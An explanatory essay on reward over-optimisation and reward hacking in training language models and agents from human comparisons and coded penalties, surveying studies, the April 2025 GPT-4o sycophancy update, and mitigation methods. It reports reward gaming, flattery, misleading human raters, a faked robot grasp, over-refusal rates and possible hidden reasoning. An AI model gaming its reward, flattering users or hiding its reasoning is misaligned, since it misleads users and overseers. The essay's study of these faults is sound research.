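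Suppose a language model starts out writing answers of 50 to 150 words. People prefer longer answers up to 200 words, but every word beyond that annoys them. A reward model trained on comparisons of these early answers learns to add one point for every 50 extra words.

| Length of answer | Predicted score | People's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2 | 2 |
| 150 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 4 | 4 |
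| 300 words | 6 | 2 |
| 400 words | 8 | 0 |

The reward model correctly scores every answer it was trained on, and the comparisons contain no mistakes. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the answers grow past 150 words, where the reward model has no data. The answers improve up to 200 words. After that, the predicted score keeps rising while people like the answers less and less. This is called over-optimisation. More comparisons of short answers wouldn't help, because none of them would include an answer that is too long.

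Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Human judges found that light training improved the summaries and heavier training made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the judges' choices.

### The curve and its formula

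Tracing the curve precisely takes more human judgments than most teams can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the gold one.

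They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score, depending on the method of optimisation:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

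The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, choosing from 10 answers gains 0.90 and choosing from 100 gains 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000.

Random noise in a reward model can't produce the fall in true quality. If the score is true quality plus independent, equally variable noise, then on average half of any increase in the score is real, so choosing the highest-scoring answer still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and also use answer length as an example.

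Reward models reached higher peaks when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. A drift penalty did no better than stopping the training early, although the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large "gold" reward model. Gao and colleagues call this the experiment's main limitation, because the gold model's labels may differ from what people want.

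### What later work found

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall across different training methods and model sizes. But a faulty reward model doesn't always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so optimising the score does no harm. Depending on the error, quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

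Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which answer quality follows a bell curve. In this model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons, one can compare every pair among 35 answers and pick the best, which on average is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, one can do the same for 775 answers, and the best is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 50% larger.

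Their experiments fitted this rule closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but the R² for a straight line was only 0.571. The practical advice is to let the model drift further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Here too, a reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, this time one with 70 billion parameters.

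Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated two coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Their formula has the same shape as the best-of-n formula above, and it predicted the gain more accurately than a version without the second coefficient. But they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.1, and choosing the better of two answers gives 0.19. Human ratings therefore support the formula only at the very start of the curve, well before any fall in the gain.

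### A taste for length, flattery and confidence

People often disagree about which answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time when comparing summaries of news articles, and the larger reward model agreed with them 66.5% of the time. Random disagreement of this kind slows learning, but the agent can exploit a bias that many people share.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such leanings. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 40% of pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness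 but only about 15% for lists, which people apparently favored nearly as much as the reward models did.

People's choices in the training data favoured some of these features only slightly, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. When just one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18, reproduces that rate. If the gap is the same in every such pair, the answer with jargon always scores higher. With a drift penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy would write it about 34 times as often as a plain answer that was equally likely before training.

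Reward models can also favour length more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, reward models favored flattering answers about as much as people did. People chose the flattering answer in about 50% of pairs, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. A team that replaces its human judges with a language model to avoid human weaknesses may therefore end up with a stronger bias toward flattery.

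Errors that human judges make confidently are harder to measure, because the researcher has to know the right answer when the judge doesn't. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wen and others in which language models learned to mislead people during training on human feedback. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers closely, which works only if the researchers can recognise a good answer themselves.

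### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

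The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The weights matter here, as they did in the rug example. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher on users' clicks. Once the clicks have a weight above 0.6, the flattering answer earns more, even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

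Users' opinions also shaped the decision to release the model. The small group who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how a user feels about an answer at the time, but the effects of bad advice may take weeks to appear.

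*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the Reddit summaries, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The episode isn't a clean test of human comparisons, because the clicks rated single answers and the same update included several other changes. OpenAI also calls its account of the causes an early assessment.

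### Which of these faults a coded penalty shares

| Fault | With a coded penalty |
|---|---|
| Taste for length | Avoids it, because a program can count words exactly, but the programmer has to choose the right length |
| Taste for flattery | Doesn't learn it from users, but a list of banned phrases misses flattery in other words |
| Belief in confident errors | Avoids it where a program can check the answer, for example by running code |
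| Over-optimisation | Shares it |
| Labels that go out of date | Has no labels, but also gets no new information about what people want |

Over-optimisation makes a reward model's predictions less accurate, whereas a formula such as mean speed stays accurate but stops matching what people want, as with the car parked on the ramp. The result is much the same, as the summaries optimised for ROUGE showed.

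Coded measurements can also help predict what people choose. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of choices between chatbot answers. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Adding four measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and its similarity to the question) raised the best score to 0.84, so noise in people's choices can't explain all of the original errors. But if raters like long answers too much, a model that uses length to predict their choices will reproduce that fault more accurately.

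### Preference as Reward

One way to limit the damage is to leave the reward model alone and change how its score reaches the agent. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference as Reward. For each prompt, the starting model writes one or more reference answers, and the agent receives

reward = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the learned score of the agent's answer and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the agent's answer to the reference answer.

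The reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the new answer is 2 points ahead and 0.998 when it is 6 ahead. Increasing the lead from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but increasing it from 6 to 8 adds only 0.002. The agent therefore gains little from extreme scores, where Fu and colleagues found the most exploitation. Limiting the reward also makes training more stable, because very large rewards make it hard to estimate the value of an answer.

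They call this "reward shaping", but the term means something different here than it did for the rug. A hand-coded preference penalty adds a programmer's view of what people dislike, while this formula adds no new information about people and only transforms a score that a model has already learned from their choices.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 33,000 examples and compared its answers with those of the starting model, which by definition scores 50%. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for length. The best point is when the model did best during training on a separate set of prompts.

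| Reward during training | Win rate at the best point | Win rate after the full pass |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score, unchanged | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Score from five merged reward models | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The model trained on the unchanged score improved as much as any other, then collapsed into answers more than twice as long as the original ones. Preference as Reward kept the model near its peak for longer, so a team could stop training at almost any point without ruining the result, but it didn't raise the peak. Its lead over simple rescaling was 3.8 percentage points, or 4.4 without the adjustment for length, both below the "at least 5" in the abstract.

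The formula can't correct the reward model's mistakes because it always rises with the learned score. The answer with the highest score for a prompt still earns the highest reward, even if people would hate it. Fu and colleagues accept that exploitation is unavoidable if training lasts long enough. With GRPO, another common training method, they saw no exploitation even without the formula, and adding it helped only slightly. All the win rates come from judgments by a language model, DeepSeek-V3, so they don't show whether people would have agreed.

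### What human data cost

Lambert describes a $500,000 contract for six weeks of human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' time for about 65,000 comparisons, and much of their own time to keep the quality high. They couldn't afford to also collect an equivalent set of well-written example summaries, so they couldn't test whether spending the money on examples would have worked as well as comparisons did.

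Each further improvement in a reward model's accuracy takes more comparisons than the last. In their experiments, doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. At that rate, an improvement of five points would take about 23 times as much data. The rule that Aouad and colleagues found implies that each further improvement in the quality of the final answers also takes more data than the last.

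A learned reward model also reflects the judgments of the particular people who supplied its data. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, then trained them to agree with the researchers. This approach is reasonable for summaries, where most people want roughly the same thing. For tasks on which people disagree about good behaviour, the researchers recommend hiring members of the groups that the system will affect and letting them help define it. Thumbs-up data come from a far larger population, but only from users who choose to click. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality can't suit every preference.

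Finally, the labels go out of date as the agent trains. A reward model with limited capacity fits the starting model's usual answers at the expense of answers that the starting model rarely writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that this fit is generally no longer the best one after the agent's first update, even with unlimited labels on the starting model's answers. The paper's remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. If the agent is now three times as likely as the starting model to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison counts six times as much. This improved the final models on summaries and chatbot answers without new labels. But it makes the estimates less stable, and it can't help with a kind of answer that appears in no comparison.

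Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gain. The second round would therefore add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with new comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Adding each round's comparisons to the old ones worked much better than training only on the latest batch. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, so a new round required only computing time, whereas a team using human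 labellers has to pay for every batch.

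## Can coded penalties and human comparisons be combined?

A programmer who writes a penalty usually knows something about what people want, even if the formula is wrong. Learning a reward model from scratch discards that knowledge, but training on the formula alone leaves its errors uncorrected. Several methods keep the formula and use human judgments to add what it lacks.

One approach treats the formula as evidence of what its author wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer picks a reward that works well in the places she has in mind, so it carries little information about other places. Suppose the household robot's programmer thought only of rooms without rugs and wrote no rug penalty. Penalties of 0, 1, 2.5 and 5 per rug cell would all have produced the same behaviour in those rooms, so the program treats the four as equally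 likely. In a room with a rug, the direct route is worth 6 at the lowest penalty and −4 at the highest, while the way round is worth 2 whatever the penalty. The robot plans for the worst case and goes round. In simulated tests, this kind of planning steered robots away from lava that their designer had forgotten, though less reliably when a classifier had first sorted every patch of ground into the familiar types. But the same caution makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that people would like. If furniture blocked the way round, this robot would refuse the job, because the direct route could be worth −4 and refusing is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

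### Repairing a coded reward

Comparisons are one way to ask. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the coded reward and add a correction, g, which a neural network calculates for every step:

repaired reward = coded reward + g

The correction starts at zero, so the first agent trains on the coded reward alone. Each round then has four stages:

1. An agent trains on the current version of the reward.
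2. A program records runs by this agent and by a reference policy, such as an older controller or a simple imitation of human behaviour.
3. A judge compares the agent's runs with the reference policy's runs.
4. The program fits a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

The reference policy gives people a contrasting run to compare. If the self-driving cars have learned to park on the ramp, two of their runs will both show parked cars, and choosing between them reveals little. The fault is obvious when one of those runs is compared with a reference run in which the cars merge.

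Many corrections to a coded reward can fit the same human comparisons, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first penalises any correction to either run in a pair that the coded reward already ranks correctly. The second penalises any correction to the run the judge preferred in a pair that the coded reward ranks wrongly. Training therefore favours fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the reward of the run the judge rejected.

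Suppose the coded rug penalty is 1, so the direct route is worth 4 and the way round is worth 2. The owner prefers the way round in 80 of 100 comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 in its favour. The correction therefore has to shift the two returns by 3.39 relative to each other. Either raising the way round or lowering the direct route by 3.39 would fit her answers equally well, but only raising the way round incurs the extra penalty. If the network subtracts the whole 3.39 from the two rug cells, the penalty on each rises by about 1.7 to 2.7, the same weight the program found earlier when it learned the rug penalty from her choices. Comparisons of trips across bare floor, which the coded reward already ranks correctly, make the network less likely to change the reward there.

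Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer lowering rewards because most known cases of reward hacking come from formulas that reward something too much. The preferred run may also come from a mediocre reference policy, whose mistakes don't deserve extra reward just because the agent's were worse. When the researchers used only the ordinary loss, the repaired reward was too high for such mistakes, and results were lower and less stable in all four tasks. The two extra terms are weighted by 10 divided by the number of pairs that the coded reward ranks correctly. Their influence fades as such pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually override the assumption that the formula's rewards are too high.

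The researchers also prove that once another round of the method no longer changes the agent's behaviour, the agent is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires a judge who never errs, judges by regret and compares every run the two policies can produce. Even then, the agent may be poor if the reference policy is poor.

### Four tests of the repair

The tests used the faulty pandemic, insulin, traffic and tomato-watering rewards.

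| Task | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Imitates governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Learned to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The rival methods included learning a reward from scratch (Christiano and colleagues) and keeping the agent close to the reference policy (Laidlaw and colleagues). After two rounds, the repaired reward produced much better agents than every rival in three of the four tasks, and it tied with learning from scratch in the fourth, traffic. By the end, no rival was ahead in any task, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in all four. The method also matched or beat its rivals when the reference policy was an untrained network. However, each result averages only three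 runs, and training for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the agent worse.

In the tomato task, learning from scratch failed. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned that runs with more visits to tomatoes were better, so it rewarded the agent every time it entered a tomato's square. The agent stayed on one square and collected that reward repeatedly. The repair method didn't have to learn to reward only the watering of dry tomatoes, because the coded reward already did that.

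The closest competing method, from *Residual Reward Models*, also adds a learned correction to a coded reward, but it uses the ordinary loss and compares the current agent's runs only with one another. In the tomato task, its first agent headed for the sprinkler that makes every plant look watered, sometimes passing three tomatoes on the way. The judge always preferred runs that watered those three, so the correction raised the reward around them. This gave later agents even less incentive to explore the rest of the grid.

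Residual reward modelling works much better when the coded reward favours roughly the right behaviour. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained only on the starting reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the learned correction reached 100%. The correction also worked when the researchers reversed the sign of the coded reward, because the network receives that reward as an input and could learn that lower values were better. When a scripted teacher got 10% of its answers wrong, the method succeeded 98.8% of the time with a hand-coded starting reward, compared with 16% for a reward model trained without a starting reward.

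Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program instead of people to judge every pair of runs from the known true reward, so nobody knows yet whether their method would save people any work. The runs are also very long. In the insulin task, each one covers 1,920 doses, or nearly a week of treatment. In the pandemic task, at one minute per pair, a person would need 104 hours for a single round. Those pairs come from only 158 runs, so people could perhaps rank the runs instead, but the researchers didn't test that.

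*Residual Reward Models* includes a small test in which volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm trying to open a window. The arm learned faster and more reliably with their answers than it did with a reward model trained from scratch. However, the volunteers saw the coded rewards on their screens, which may have influenced their answers.

### Adding people's reasons

A coded reward can describe a job correctly and still leave out how people want it done. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot on

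total reward = task reward + λ × learned human reward

The coded task reward gave the robot points for reaching its goal and penalised collisions, closeness to obstacles and jerky control. The human reward came from 350 comparisons between drives with the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose the better drive and ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers don't report how many people supplied these answers.

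Comparisons don't fix the scale of a learned reward, so Nayak and colleagues put the two rewards on a common scale. In some versions, they also penalised large human rewards and abrupt changes between steps, which the table calls smoothing. Three people then compared drives without knowing which robot had made them.

| Human reward learned from | Reached goal, λ = 0.1 | Reached goal, λ = 0.2 | Judges' preference, λ = 0.1 | Judges' preference, λ = 0.2 |
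|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

A robot trained on the task reward alone reached its goal in 67.5% of runs, so adding a human reward learned only from choices brought no improvement, and the judges disliked the resulting drives. Having people give reasons for their choices helped a great deal, but smoothing helped at least as much and didn't require any reasons. A team trying this method should probably start with smoothing.

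The test was small, with about 30 runs per robot in four scenes. The researchers also don't specify which robot's drives each version competed against, so the judges' percentages are more useful for ranking the four versions than for measuring their quality.

### A fixed score for bad endings

Early work on training language models from human comparisons included a hand-coded rule. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. To make judging easier, the program showed people only continuations that had a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut the text off there. During training, continuations without such a full stop received a fixed score of −1. Summaries received the same score if they had no line break between the 55th and 75th tokens.

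Ziegler and colleagues call the full stop a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. For example, the full stop in "Mr." would count as one. They used this approximation because it was easy to add and good enough for the purpose.

The rule also discouraged bad endings without ruling them out. The researchers had scaled the learned reward so that the starting model's continuations averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A badly ended continuation scored −1, only one standard deviation below average. If a properly ended continuation had a learned score of −2, the model could score higher by leaving out the full stop.

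The same project shows that penalising an easily counted fault isn't always safe. After training on 60,000 human labels, the summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A program could easily have penalised copying, but this might have made the summaries less accurate as well as more original. When the researchers checked a sample, the copying models' summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written examples.

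### Rules that a language model checks

Ordinary code can find a full stop but has trouble recognising a judgmental tone. In 2024, OpenAI researchers gave such checks to a language model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". For each answer, a grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

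total = learned helpfulness reward + sum of (weight × probability)

A program chose the weights so that the total would rank answers in the order the policy required. For each pair, its loss was

loss = max(0, 1 + total of worse answer − total of better answer)

The programmer writes the rules, and the program calculates how much weight each one gets. The loss is zero once the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the other's. Suppose the helpfulness reward gives a polite refusal 0.3 and a judgmental one 0.4. If the grading model is certain about the tone and the two answers don't differ in any other way, the weight on judgmental language has to be −1.1 or lower for the loss to be zero.

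A language model produced the example answers for fitting the weights, including refusals with deliberate faults. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grading model's instructions. They then compared three ways of training a large model. Team members judged the answers without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Answers without prohibited content | Acceptable requests not refused |
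|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human comparisons on safety added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety data was the safest, but it refused about one acceptable request in seven. An earlier version had refused all such requests because the comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals, so the team had to repair the data. In another of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured answers that gave people at risk of self-harm an American hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. Correcting an annotation problem often requires new labels, whereas a programmer can often change a written rule without them.

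This test favours the rules, because the judges knew the policy well and the rules implement it. The experiment doesn't show whether users would have chosen the same policy. The method also depends on an accurate grader. The largest grading model judged 93.6% of the statements in the hand-labelled set correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. The learned reward still helped, because when the researchers removed it from the safety prompts, a medium-sized model refused slightly more acceptable requests.

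*SAVeR²* (2026) reports that written scoring guidelines brought the safety scores assigned by a language model significantly closer to those of human annotators. Its safety reward is also a weighted sum, so the designers still had to choose the weight of each part.

### Rules for reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek used no learned rewards when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. An accuracy rule checks the final answer, which the model has to put in a specified place, such as a box. A format rule requires the model to write its reasoning between designated markers. The developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training.

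The format rule doesn't assess the quality of the reasoning. If the format rule and the correctness rule each give a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets the same reward as a right answer in the wrong format. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions evidence that a well-designed prompt can get a model to follow the format without a separate reward, and warns that format rewards may encourage reward hacking.

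R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, but neither fault broke its rules. For the full R1 model, the developers added a rule that rewarded consistent language. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, explains that they added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, alongside the rules for reasoning, only at the last stage, when the model's reasoning was solid enough to make this feasible.

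Besides length penalties like those described earlier, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* mentions a rule that encourages longer reasoning when the answer is wrong and shorter reasoning when it is right. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that a strong length penalty could teach a model to do some of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, the written reasoning would be less useful to somebody checking how the model reached its answer, and neither the accuracy rule nor the length rule would measure that drawback.

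### Penalties written during training

A program can't verify a counselling reply or a short story, so developers may still want a learned reward for them, despite the risk of over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the learned reward and add penalties as the model develops undesirable behaviours.

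Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, along with their scores, and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if the habit appears in answers to at least two different prompts. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current list:

reward = learned score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

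The program drops a penalty when no answer sampled at a step triggers it. Training continues while the larger model writes new penalties.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each task. The counselling reward came from clinical psychologists' judgments, and the story reward came from human preferences between stories. The researchers estimated the quality of the answers with separate benchmarks.

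| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Average learned score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Learned score only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Learned score only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, the model got lower scores from the learned reward model but did better on both benchmarks. Without them, about 60% of its counselling replies started opening with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

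A psychologist who compares two replies has no reason to mark one down for beginning with "Okay". The overuse becomes apparent only when somebody reads hundreds of replies together, so ordinary pairwise comparisons miss it. A programmer would also be unlikely to think of it before training.

Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the counselling habits to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy at predicting preferences was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. But the language model exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. Using longer simulated conversations, which included the repetition in the reward model's input, didn't prevent the exploitation either.

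The method can only respond to a habit after it has appeared, and some common habits persisted at low rates. The penalty's fixed weight may be one reason. If a habit adds 0.7 to the learned score, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a net gain of 0.2. The judge model also adds computing time because it has to read every answer.

The language model that scored the main counselling results also wrote the penalties, so it might have favoured answers without the penalised habits. But a different judge, Kimi K3, also gave the model trained with penalties a higher final score, 4.06 compared with 3.54. Both judges are language models, so the result still needs checking with psychologists or patients.

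### What to code and what to compare

Baldo and colleagues, like Lambert, describe a shift to rewards that a program can check. For open-ended work, some developers had turned by 2026 to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Baldo and colleagues cite reports by DeepSeek and by the team behind the Kimi models as examples, but they don't say how much of the training uses each kind of reward.

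Like a formula, a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and it can also be hard to apply. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared rubric. For a quality such as cheerfulness, human comparisons can also work better than a ready-made score. Ziegler and colleagues compared cheerful continuations from two models, one trained on 5,000 human comparisons and the other on scores from a classifier of product reviews. People preferred the first model's continuations in 77% of cases.

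The experiments suggest a division of work based on what a program can check and what people can recognise.

| What people want | Suitable signal |
|---|---|
| A correct final answer to a mathematics problem | A program that checks the answer |
| Motor force below a known limit | A coded penalty on the sensor reading |
| Refusals without a judgmental tone | A written rule that a language model checks |
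| A vivid story or a comfortable drive | Human comparisons |
| No exploitation of a faulty formula | Comparisons between the current agent and ordinary behaviour |
| No habit repeated across hundreds of answers | A search through many answers, then a penalty |

The designer also has to decide how to combine the penalty with the learned reward, because if the two are added, a high enough learned reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. For example, if a limit on a care robot's force protects patients from injury, the designer should enforce that limit separately and use human comparisons to choose among movements that stay within it.
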